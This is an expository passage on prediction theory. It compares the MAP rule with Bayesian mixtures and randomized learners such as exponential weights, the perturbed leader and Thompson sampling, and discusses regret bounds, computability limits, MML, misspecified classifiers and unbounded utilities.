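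The protection leads to more errors when the data are easy. On 10,000 zeros, following the leader is wrong at most once, while exponential weights with this learning rate makes about 30 errors on average, because the weight on "always 1" falls slowly. De Rooij and colleagues propose FlipFlop, an algorithm that alternates between following the leader and a version of exponential weights. Its regret is within a constant factor of the smaller of the regret of following the leader and that version's guaranteed bound.

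The formula for η also requires knowing T in advance. A player who doesn't know T can lower the rate as the game goes on. A rate of 2√(ln K / t) in round t keeps the regret of order √(T ln K), according to *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting that treats exponential weights as a smoothed form of following the leader.

### What the opponent may see

The opponent may know the algorithm, the experts, their weights and every earlier draw. The only condition is that the opponent chooses the bit without seeing the current draw. An opponent who sees it can make the player wrong every time. Pseudorandom numbers offer no protection against an opponent who knows the generator and its starting value, because that opponent can compute the draw.

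The player also has to randomize again in each round. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, point out that if a player randomizes only once, at the start, and keeps using the result, an opponent who watches the guesses may work out what it was. They prove that if the player randomizes independently in every round, any such bound on expected loss for sequences fixed in advance also holds against an opponent who reacts to earlier guesses. Their proof requires that the player learns after each round how every expert did, including those the player didn't follow.

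These are bounds on an average, so an unlucky player can do worse. With fresh draws on a fixed sequence and 5,000 expected errors, Hutter and Poland's inequality gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the actual number of errors differs from 5,000 by more than 212.

### Infinitely many experts

An infinite list of experts can't have equal weights, but the proof hardly changes. Start expert i with a prior weight w_i, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The total W is then at least w_i · e^(−η·L_i), so for every expert i

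expected errors ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)/η + ηT/8.

The best learning rate now depends on which expert turns out to be good, which the player doesn't know at the start. With η = √(8/T), the regret relative to expert i is at most √(T/8) · (1 + ln(1/w_i)). Over a million rounds, this bound is about 5,255 errors for an expert with weight 2^−20. If the player had set η for that weight, the bound would be 2,633.

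Hutter and Poland remove most of the difference by using two levels of learners. They group the experts by prior weight, run a learner with its own learning rate on each group, and treat these learners as the experts of a top-level learner. The regret relative to expert i is then at most about 2√(2T · ln(1/w_i)) when ln(1/w_i) is large. Their learners use random perturbations, described below, instead of exponential weights.

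A specialised expert may have a tiny prior weight, which weakens the guarantee relative to it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) addresses a similar problem for the Solomonoff mixture by giving the reference machine access to the observer's background data. The paper claims that the resulting mixture has low regret against any expert the observer could use in practice, because whatever made that expert good is already in the data.

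### Three ways of using one hypothesis at a time

The MAP rule and the random draw both act on one hypothesis in each round. Hutter and Poland's method, following the perturbed leader, is a third way of doing so. It goes back to work by James Hannan in 1957, and Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala simplified it in 2003. In each round the player gives every expert a random bonus, q_i/η, where q_i comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The player then follows the expert with the smallest

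L_i + ln(1/w_i)/η − q_i/η.

Without the last term, this is the MAP rule for the noisy hypotheses. If two experts have equal weights and one has made d more errors than the other, the player follows the one with more errors with probability ½ · e^(−ηd).

The table compares the methods on 10,000 bits of 010101..., with the two constant experts and η = 0.0235. It also includes the mixture of the same noisy hypotheses, which guesses whichever bit has more total weight. All ties go to 1.

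| Method | Chance of following the expert that is one error behind | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| MAP rule (following the leader) | 0 | 10,000 |
| Mixture, guessing the more probable bit | 0 (it guesses with the heavier side) | 10,000 |
| Random draw by weight | 0.494 | 5,029 |
| Perturbed leader | 0.488 | 5,058 |

The second and third rows use the same weights. The mixture uses them to average the hypotheses and is wrong every time, while the random draw acts on a single hypothesis and is wrong about half the time. The perturbed leader doesn't calculate an average. It runs the same search as the MAP rule on slightly altered scores. The opponent's inability to predict the guess is therefore what protects the last two methods at a fixed stake.

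For K equally weighted experts, Hutter and Poland prove that the perturbed leader's regret is at most 2√(T ln K) with a learning rate of √(ln K / T). In the example this is 167, compared with 59 for exponential weights. Their proof compares the player with an imaginary cheat who counts the current round's errors when choosing the leader. The cheat's expected errors exceed expert i's by at most ln(1/w_i)/η. The real player lacks only the current round's errors, and the random bonuses ensure that one more round changes an expert's chance of selection by at most a factor of e^η. Without the bonuses, a single error can change that chance from 0 to 1, and the opponent in the example does this repeatedly.

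A random draw can also reduce the errors of the mixture over coins of every bias, which was wrong on every bit of 010101... in the previous section. In *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction*, Lewi, Kaplan and Mansour (2019) use the same posterior but draw one bias from it in each round, and guess 1 if that bias is above 1/2. Thompson sampling is the usual name for acting on a hypothesis drawn from the posterior. After 10,000 bits of 010101..., the expected number of errors is about 5,039 instead of 10,000. They prove that the expected regret relative to the better of always guessing 0 and always guessing 1 is of order √T on the worst sequences of T bits. For a given number of 0s and 1s, with the 0s in the minority, the worst sequences consist of pairs 01 or 10 until the 0s run out, followed by the remaining 1s. The regret stays below a constant on the best sequences, which start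 with all the 1s and end with the 0s.

This differs from guessing 1 with a probability equal to the mixture's forecast. If 30 per cent of the bits are 1s, in no particular order, that method is wrong about 42 per cent of the time. After many bits, nearly every bias drawn from the posterior is below 1/2, so Lewi and colleagues' predictor guesses 0 and is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

Random choice doesn't guarantee low regret if the weights change too fast. Suppose the list contains two coins, with biases of 0.1 and 0.9, and the player draws one by posterior weight and guesses its more probable bit. A single 0 raises the odds on the first coin by a factor of 9, so the player guesses another 0 with probability 0.9. On 010101... the player then expects 7,000 errors in 10,000 rounds, and the regret grows linearly. The player is using exponential weights with η = ln 9 (about 2.2), almost a hundred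 times the recommended rate. With deterministic hypotheses, a hypothesis's weight drops to zero at its first error, so the opponent can eliminate the hypotheses one after another.

The recommended rate of 0.0235 corresponds to a noise rate of about 0.494, so the player treats each expert as hardly better than a coin toss, however good its record. This is hard to defend as an estimate of the experts' reliability, and the justification for it is the regret bound.

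A related difficulty is that a player who believes the mixture's forecasts has no reason to randomize unless the forecasts leave something out, such as an opponent who reacts to the guesses. By those forecasts, a random guess's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs of the two definite guesses, so it is never better than naming the more probable bit. Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, give the learner a prior over what the opponent will do in future rounds, instead of over which expert is right. The learner's regret then equals the regret it expected at the start plus an excess that depends on how well the prior holds up against the actual opponent. With finitely many experts, this again gives the optimal rates.

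### When an intermediate action replaces the draw

The player doesn't need to randomize if the rules allow staking any amount up to a dollar. A player who would have guessed 1 with probability p can instead stake 2p − 1 dollars on a 1, where a negative amount means a stake on 0. Whichever bit comes up, the player then wins or loses exactly what the random guess would have won or lost on average. The opponent gains nothing by seeing the stake in advance. On 10,000 bits of 010101..., a player who sets the stakes by exponential weights loses about 59 dollars, while one who always stakes a full dollar on the more probable bit loses 10,000 dollars.

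In the mailing list discussion he began, Ebtekar states the general condition that for every random choice between actions A and B, some third action C must do at least as well as the random choice does on average. Sets of actions with this property are convex in the relevant sense. The stakes between −1 and 1 dollar form such a set, but the two guesses do not. Marcus Hutter replied that the loss matters as well as the set. If the player can also guess any number between 0 and 1, and guesses are scored in the natural linear way, the player can avoid randomizing, but if either the set or the loss isn't convex, randomizing is unavoidable. In Tor Lattimore's example, only two guesses are available, and a deterministic guesser is wrong in every round and so has a regret of at least T/2.

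Under a linear score, the intermediate action is exactly as good as the random draw, so the regret is still of order √T. If the loss is curved, the intermediate action can be strictly better. Suppose two experts with equal weight predict 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 whichever bit occurs, while following one of the experts at random has an average loss of 1/2. Hutter mentioned in the same discussion that the regret can fall to the order of log T when the loss is curved. Lattimore added that this generally requires curvature, either in the loss or in the boundary of the action set. For squared error the regret can stay bounded, as it does under log loss.

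Proportional betting, which is equivalent to log loss, belongs with these cases, so the mixture keeps its constant bound there without tossing a coin.

### Learners that a program can run

Randomizing doesn't remove the limit that Putnam found, because a program can still contradict a computable learner by playing the bit the learner is less likely to guess. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, proves that on some computable sequence such a learner is expected to err in at least a third of the rounds, so it can't have small regret relative to every computable expert. This is consistent with the bound for infinitely many experts, because no program can list all the predictors that always halt without including some that don't.

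Leshem therefore uses a smaller class, the primitive-recursive predictors. Roughly, these are programs in which the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop starts, so they all halt and a program can list them. The class includes every predictor with a finite memory and many standard methods of data compression. His learner uses exponential weights and adds the experts gradually. Expert number e (counting from 0) has prior weight 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)) and joins after 2^e − 1 rounds. On every sequence of N bits, the expected regret relative to that expert is at most

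2^e + C · √N · (1 + ln(e + 2)),

where C is a constant. The first term covers the rounds before the expert joined. For expert number 40 it is about a trillion, so the guarantee says nothing useful about that expert until the game is much longer than that. Leshem presents the result as a statement about what is computable and makes no claim of practical efficiency. By the contradiction argument, the learner itself can't be primitive recursive, so it has to be more powerful than all the experts it combines.

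Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, determine exactly which classes allow such a learner. In their game, the opponent names a whole number in each round and the learner guesses its label, 0 or 1. A hypothesis assigns a label to every number. The opponent can stay consistent with a class without ever settling on one of its members. For example, if each hypothesis assigns 1 to exactly one number, the opponent can answer 0 forever, because some hypothesis always fits the answers so far. The condition for learning therefore applies to an extended class, which also includes every function that agrees with some member up to any given finite point. A program that tosses coins can keep the expected regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, on every sequence of labels, if and only if some program can list a set of always-halting hypotheses that contains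 this extended class.

They also construct a class for which some program makes only finitely many errors when the labels fit the class, but no program achieves the regret guarantee when the labels may be arbitrary. For learners that don't have to be programs, success in the first setting always implies success in the second. The usual way to convert a learner for the first setting into one for the second is to run it on many imagined histories and treat the results as experts. This can fail for programs because a program that works only on labels that fit the class may never halt on the others.

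## Arguments for acting on a single hypothesis

The MAP rule has performed worse in most of these comparisons, yet most people who build models end up using a single model. Some of their reasons are unrelated to error counts or bankrolls.

### Nobody can compute the full mixture

A calculation can approach the Solomonoff mixture's forecasts but can't show how close it has come. Suppose an unfinished calculation has missed programs that carry a share δ of the posterior weight. The full forecast is 1 − δ times the forecast from the programs found so far, plus δ times the forecast from the missing ones, so it differs from the forecast found so far by at most δ. If 1 per cent of the weight is missing, the error is at most 0.01. But nobody knows δ, because some of the programs still running may be short ones that will eventually fit the data.

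The exact MAP choice over all programs is uncomputable, as in the elusive model paradox, but a program can approach it. To find the shortest program that fits n bits of data, it can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that has so far reproduced the data. The search can start with a program that contains the data and prints it, which is n + c bits long for some constant c. Each replacement is at least one bit shorter, so the candidate changes at most n + c times and is eventually correct. But a shorter program that is still running might yet print the data, so nobody can be sure that the current candidate is final.

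Stopping the search early is also riskier for the MAP rule. A candidate one bit longer than the shortest program may predict the wrong bit with certainty, whereas the mixture's error is limited by the total weight of the hypotheses it has missed. With enough data, the search may never find anything shorter than a program that prints the data verbatim. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* similarly argues that, with as much data as people have, finding even one program that reproduces all of it is too hard.

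The computational argument is stronger when the list of hypotheses is finite and all of them are computable. A program can then follow either rule, but the MAP rule may take much less computation. A good search method may find the most probable hypothesis without checking all of them, and the predictor then has to run only that one. Practitioners often use the MAP choice because the full Bayesian calculation takes too much computation, according to Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (2007). Saving computation is a good reason to accept somewhat worse forecasts.

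Someone who prefers the mixture may answer that it is an ideal for real methods to approach. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard". The usual way to approximate it is to limit the number of computation steps and raise the limit as computers improve. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives researchers any guidance, for three reasons.

- Any computable predictor already counts as an approximation. One can design a universal machine on which the limited calculation runs only that predictor.
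- There are infinitely many Solomonoff mixtures, one for each universal machine, and the theory doesn't determine which one to approximate.
- Every computable approximation loses the mixture's distinctive property of learning every computable sequence, by Putnam's argument. Two approximations needn't even converge on the same forecasts.

Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the mixture amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He recommends instead working out what a method assumes and which kinds of data those assumptions suit. He applies this to recent work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute simple functions, with simplicity measured by a standard compression algorithm. He finds this interesting as a fact about one particular bias, but he sees little use in treating that bias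 as a stand-in for a universal one.

His criticism applies equally to the shortest program as an ideal, so it is no reason to prefer the MAP rule. It also does not apply to ordinary mixtures. The log₂(1/w) bound on regret holds for a mixture of three coins as well as for a mixture of all programs, and anyone can compute the forecasts of three coins.

### Stating a theory and making a forecast

A single hypothesis is useful for more than forecasting. A scientist can write it down, teach it to a student, work out what it implies and design an experiment that might refute it. Doing the same with ten thousand weighted hypotheses would be hard.

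The statistician Chris Wallace and his colleagues built a theory of inference around this kind of statement. Their minimum message length (MML) principle, a close relative of MDL, is to choose the theory that gives the shortest message stating both the theory and the data. In *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy defend MML against the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, who treat accurate prediction as the goal of science. Dowe and his co-authors reply that inferring the most probable theory is at least as important a goal, and that the two goals can require different answers.

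They illustrate this with a weather forecast. A cold front will arrive early tomorrow with probability 0.4, in which case the maximum will be 20 °C, and otherwise the maximum will be 30 °C. Someone who wants to name the correct temperature should say 30. Someone who wants to be close on average might say 26, although the maximum will almost certainly not be 26. (They write that 26 makes sense if the cost is proportional to the distance from the right answer. In fact 30 is better under that cost, with an average miss of 4 degrees against 4.8. The forecast of 26 is best if the cost is the square of the distance.)

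Their more serious example is a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948. Suppose someone weighs each of many objects twice on the same scales, without knowing the objects' true weights, and wants to know how noisy the scales are. If the true variance of the noise is 4, three methods of estimating it converge to three different values as the number of objects grows.

| Method | Estimated variance |
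|---|---|
| Choose the values that make the data most probable | 2 |
| MML | 4 |
| Choose the values expected to give the best forecasts | 6 |

The third answer is wrong as the variance of the scales but right for predicting a third weighing. The best estimate of an object's weight is the average of its two readings, which has an error variance of 2. A new reading adds noise with a variance of 4, so the difference between that reading and the estimate has a variance of 6. Dowe and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to be surprised as little as possible by new data should use the predictive distribution, a mixture of all the theories, and that someone who wants to know where the data came from should use MML.

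Their argument for inference also does not directly support the MAP rule, because the MML choice is not always the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. For continuous quantities, the highest point of the posterior density depends on how one describes the hypotheses. Suppose a coin's bias θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first toss is a 1. The posterior density of θ is 2θ, which is highest at θ = 1. But one can also describe the same coin by θ², its probability of giving two 1s in a row. The posterior density of θ² is flat, so the MAP rule no longer selects a single value.

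Strict MML avoids this by grouping the possible data and assigning one estimate to each group, so that the expected message is as short as possible. For 100 tosses and a uniform prior, the whole range of biases reduces to ten estimates. Any count from 33 to 49 heads gives an estimate of 0.41, and any count from 50 to 66 gives 0.58. A coin with a bias of 0.41 produces 49 heads about a quarter as often as it produces 41, so a count of 49 hardly rules out that estimate. Once the ten estimates have their weights, strict MML picks the one with the highest posterior weight. It is therefore the MAP rule applied to a constructed list, and for this kind of problem the list determines what counts as one hypothesis. Constructing the groups is NP-hard in general (no known method does it in reasonable time on large problems), so practitioners use approximations.

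The estimates still aren't ideal as forecasts. After 49 heads in 100 tosses, the mixture over all biases gives another head a probability of 0.49, while the strict MML estimate is 0.41. One more head in the data would have moved the MML estimate to 0.58.

A well-chosen single theory can still predict well. Dowe and colleagues report a test in which Wallace used MML and a version of Akaike's criterion, the method that Forster and Sober recommend, to fit polynomials to ten noisy points from a trigonometric curve. Over 1,000 trials, the average squared error was 0.19 for MML and 15.8 for Akaike's criterion. But Akaike's criterion also selects a single polynomial, so the test did not compare MML with a mixture.

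The best reply to the argument from explanation is that a person can publish one theory but consider many when choosing how to act. Naming a theory and choosing an action are different tasks with different payoffs, so a forecaster need not use the same answer for both. Someone who acted as if the leading theory were certain would see no reason to pay for a test of it, as in the inspection example. And someone who is told only the leading theory doesn't learn how much weight its rivals had. In the insurance example, that person would hear that the house is safe and would go without insurance.

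### When no hypothesis in the class is true

Often nobody believes that any hypothesis on the list is exactly true. If none is, the theorems that guarantee convergence to the truth no longer apply, and choosing the best hypothesis is not always more robust than averaging false ones. Grünwald and Langford constructed a problem in which both the MAP rule and the mixture keep making too many errors however much data they receive.

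In the classification task, each example has a list of features and a label, 0 or 1, and a classifier predicts the label from the features. To turn a classifier into a hypothesis that Bayes' rule can handle, one can assume that it errs at random at some unknown rate, which is the same for every example. When asked how they would approach this problem, three Bayesians all chose this conversion.

In a typical case of their construction, one good classifier errs on 20 per cent of examples, and infinitely many bad classifiers err on 35 per cent. The bad classifiers' errors follow a pattern that the hypotheses don't allow for. Every bad classifier is right on the easy examples, which make up 30 per cent of the total. On the other 70 per cent, each one guesses at random, independently of the others.

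After m examples, about 0.7m have been hard. A given bad classifier has classified all of the hard ones correctly with probability 2^(−0.7m), so among the first 2^(0.7m) bad classifiers, about one has a perfect record by luck. The kth classifier's prior weight is only slightly less than 1/k, so the lucky one has a prior weight of roughly 2^(−0.7m).

| Classifier | Bits to name it | Bits for the labels | Total |
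|---|---|---|---|
| Good | a few | about 7,220 | about 7,220 |
| Lucky | about 7,000 | almost none | about 7,000 |

The good classifier needs 0.722 bits per label to encode its errors, which occur 20 per cent of the time. The MAP rule and MDL therefore choose the lucky classifier, which then errs on 35 per cent of new examples. By the time enough data arrive to reveal this, another classifier further down the list has a perfect record. Grünwald and Langford prove that the error rate can stay arbitrarily close to 36 per cent.

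Their proof for the mixture uses a variant in which 40 per cent of examples are hard for every classifier. On the easy examples, the good classifier is always right, while the bad ones are all wrong together on, say, one in twelve. The good classifier therefore errs on 20 per cent of all examples and the bad ones on 25 per cent. Lucky guesses again give the bad classifiers nearly all the posterior weight, so the mixture is wrong whenever they are all wrong together, and its error rate stays at 25 per cent or more. They can prove error rates only up to about 26 per cent, but they suspect that the mixture can do as badly as the MAP rule.

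In this case, the mixture doesn't converge to the best classifier even with unlimited data, although that classifier is on the list and may have a large prior weight. This failure occurs even if the prior is correct about how likely each classifier is to be the best one.

The mixture's guarantee for log loss still holds, however, because it doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true. In the first construction, the lucky classifier alone limits the mixture's total log loss to at most about 0.7 bits per example, less than the good classifier's 0.722. In proportional betting, a bettor using the mixture would therefore end up with more money than one who had followed the good classifier from the start. The MAP rule has no such guarantee. With a uniform prior on the error rate, it assigns the lucky classifier an error rate of zero, predicts the next label with certainty, and has a 35 per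 cent chance of infinite log loss.

Grünwald and Langford do describe a way of selecting one classifier that succeeds. It minimises

(observed error rate) + √((ln(1/w) + ln m) / 2m),

where w is the classifier's prior weight. After 10,000 examples, the lucky classifier scores about 0.49. If the good classifier has a prior weight of 1/2, it scores about 0.22 and wins. A defender of single hypotheses can fairly point to this rule, but it doesn't choose by posterior weight.

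Selecting one classifier isn't necessary for success either. Each classifier is an expert in the sense of the previous section, so the bound for exponential weights applies. With a prior weight of 1/2 on the good classifier and a learning rate of √(8/T), a player who draws a classifier at random in each of 10,000 rounds can expect at most about 60 more errors than the good classifier makes. Both methods succeed because they treat a perfect record as much weaker evidence than Bayes' rule does under the assumption of constant noise.

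Averaging can increase the number of errors. In another example from Grünwald and Langford, one of three classifiers, picked at random for each case, is right, and the other two both output the same random bit. Each classifier errs a third of the time. A majority vote errs half the time, because the two classifiers that share a bit outvote the correct one whenever that bit is wrong. Yet the equal blend of the three has a log loss of 0.79 bits per case, against 0.92 for any one of them. If the list of hypotheses includes every fixed blend of the three, one would expect a Bayesian learner to settle on the equal blend and err half the time. If the list contains only the three separate classifiers, chance usually gives one of them most of the weight, and the problem mostly disappears.

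Grünwald and Langford concede that their main problem is unlikely to arise in practice, because it requires an extremely rich class of classifiers. With a finite list of n classifiers, they predict trouble only while there are fewer than about log₂ n examples, although for a list of 2^1,000 that still means the first 1,000 examples.

### Utilities without an upper limit

Expected utility under the mixture is an infinite sum that may not have a finite value. Suppose an agent receives a utility of 2^n if the next bits are exactly n 1s followed by a 0. A program can reproduce the data so far, print n 1s and then print 0s forever. Apart from a fixed number of bits, it needs only about 2 log₂ n bits to specify n. Its weight is therefore at least c/n² for some constant c, and it contributes at least c · 2^n / n² to the expected utility. This is about 10c for n = 10, 2,600c for n = 20 and 1.2 million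 c for n = 30. The terms keep growing, so the sum is infinite. More data doesn't prevent this, because programs of this kind fit any finite string.

Peter de Blanc proved a general result in 2007 about an agent that chooses an input to an unknown computable function and gets utility from the output. The agent gives a positive weight to every computable function that fits the known data, and some program can compute a positive lower bound for each weight. If the utility function is also computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every input does not converge.

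The problem remains even if utilities grow more slowly or weights fall faster. A program can contain a copy of its own text, calculate a lower bound on its own weight, and then search for an outcome whose utility has an absolute value greater than 1 divided by that bound. Each such program contributes at least 1 or at most −1 to the sum, and there are infinitely many of them. If utilities are bounded below but not above, every action has infinite expected utility, so the agent can't rank them. If utilities are unbounded in both directions, the sum may be undefined.

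The MAP rule avoids this because it uses only ĥ. If ĥ is deterministic, each action has one outcome and one finite utility. But a probabilistic ĥ can bring the problem back. If ĥ is a fair coin and the payoff for n 1s followed by a 0 is again 2^n, every n adds 1/2 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The Solomonoff mixture is itself one of the hypotheses when the list includes semimeasures that a program can approximate from below.

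A drawback of this escape is that the MAP rule ignores a hypothesis with a weight of 0.3 as completely as one with a weight of 10^−30, whatever is at stake. This is why the homeowner declined insurance at any price.

Bounded utility solves the problem without that drawback. If every utility lies between 0 and B, the expected utility sum converges to a value in the same range. Hypotheses with a combined weight of δ can change the comparison between two actions by at most δB. If B is one million, a hypothesis of weight 10^−12 can shift the comparison by at most a millionth of a unit, while one of weight 0.001 can shift it by up to 1,000. The agent can therefore ignore extremely improbable hypotheses and still take a one per cent risk seriously.

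But a bound restricts what the agent can value, and some people will reject it. Someone who thinks that saving another life always matters equally, however many are already safe, has unbounded utility. An agent close to the upper limit has almost nothing left to gain, so it will refuse even small risks for enormous improvements. If B is very large, very improbable hypotheses can still determine the agent's choice.

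### A mixture over the few heaviest hypotheses

A forecaster with limited computing power can compromise by keeping only the hypotheses with the most prior weight and averaging those. Let W be their total prior weight. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weight of each kept hypothesis is w(h)/W, so the truncated mixture gives the data x the probability

M′(x) = Σ (w(h)/W) · h(x), over the kept hypotheses.

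This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms as before, the regret relative to a kept hypothesis with prior weight w is at most

log₂(W/w).

Since W is at most 1, this bound is never worse than the full mixture's bound of log₂(1/w). If W is 0.9 and w is 0.05, the bound falls from 4.32 bits to 4.17. If we picture the mixture as a pool of managers, the remaining managers share the money of those who were dismissed.

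No such bound holds relative to a hypothesis that was dropped. Suppose the forecaster keeps coins with biases of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and drops one with a bias of 0.3. If 30 per cent of the bits are 1s, the best of the kept coins is the fair one, and its loss is 0.12 bits per round higher than the dropped coin's. After 1,000 rounds, the truncated mixture is about 120 bits behind the dropped coin. If all the kept hypotheses are deterministic, a single bit can refute them all and make the loss infinite. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* describes the same weakness for time limits, since a predictor that leaves out slow programs may have left out the true one.

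One can calculate how long a fixed selection of hypotheses is safe. Suppose it includes the fair coin with a prior weight of 1/8, and the dropped hypotheses have a combined prior weight of 2^−40. After n bits, the fair coin's prior weight times the probability it assigns to the data is 2^−(n+3), while the same products for the dropped hypotheses sum to at most 2^−40. Their share of the posterior weight is therefore at most 2^(n−37). This bound is less than one part in 100,000 after 20 bits, but it reaches 1 after 37 bits and no longer limits their share. Grünwald and Langford use similar reasoning to show that, with m examples, only classifiers with a prior weight above roughly 2^−m matter. In the worst case, the prior weight that one can safely leave out halves with every new bit.

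The alternative is to choose the selection again as data arrive, keeping the hypotheses that are heaviest now. The bound of log₂(W/w) then no longer holds by itself, because a hypothesis that joins late made its good forecasts before it had any influence. Let T be the sum of w(h) · h(x) over the selection. Each change adds

log₂(T_new / T_old)

to the bound, where both totals include the latest bit. If the old selection still has 99 per cent of the posterior weight when the change occurs, the cost is at most 0.015 bits, and a thousand such changes cost at most 15 bits. With only one hypothesis in the selection, this procedure is the MAP rule. In the example with three coins, the opponent made the rule pay a substantial cost at almost every change.

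The earlier list of 1,024 hypotheses, each predicting a single 1 at a different step, shows what a small selection can achieve. Suppose the last hypothesis is true, and the forecaster always keeps the ten lowest-numbered survivors. At each step until near the end, nine of the ten predict a 0, so a majority vote among them makes at most one error, compared with 1,023 for the MAP rule. But because a new hypothesis replaces each refuted one, the forecaster keeps giving those 0s a probability of only 0.9. The total log loss is about 157 bits, compared with 10 for the full mixture and infinity for the MAP rule.
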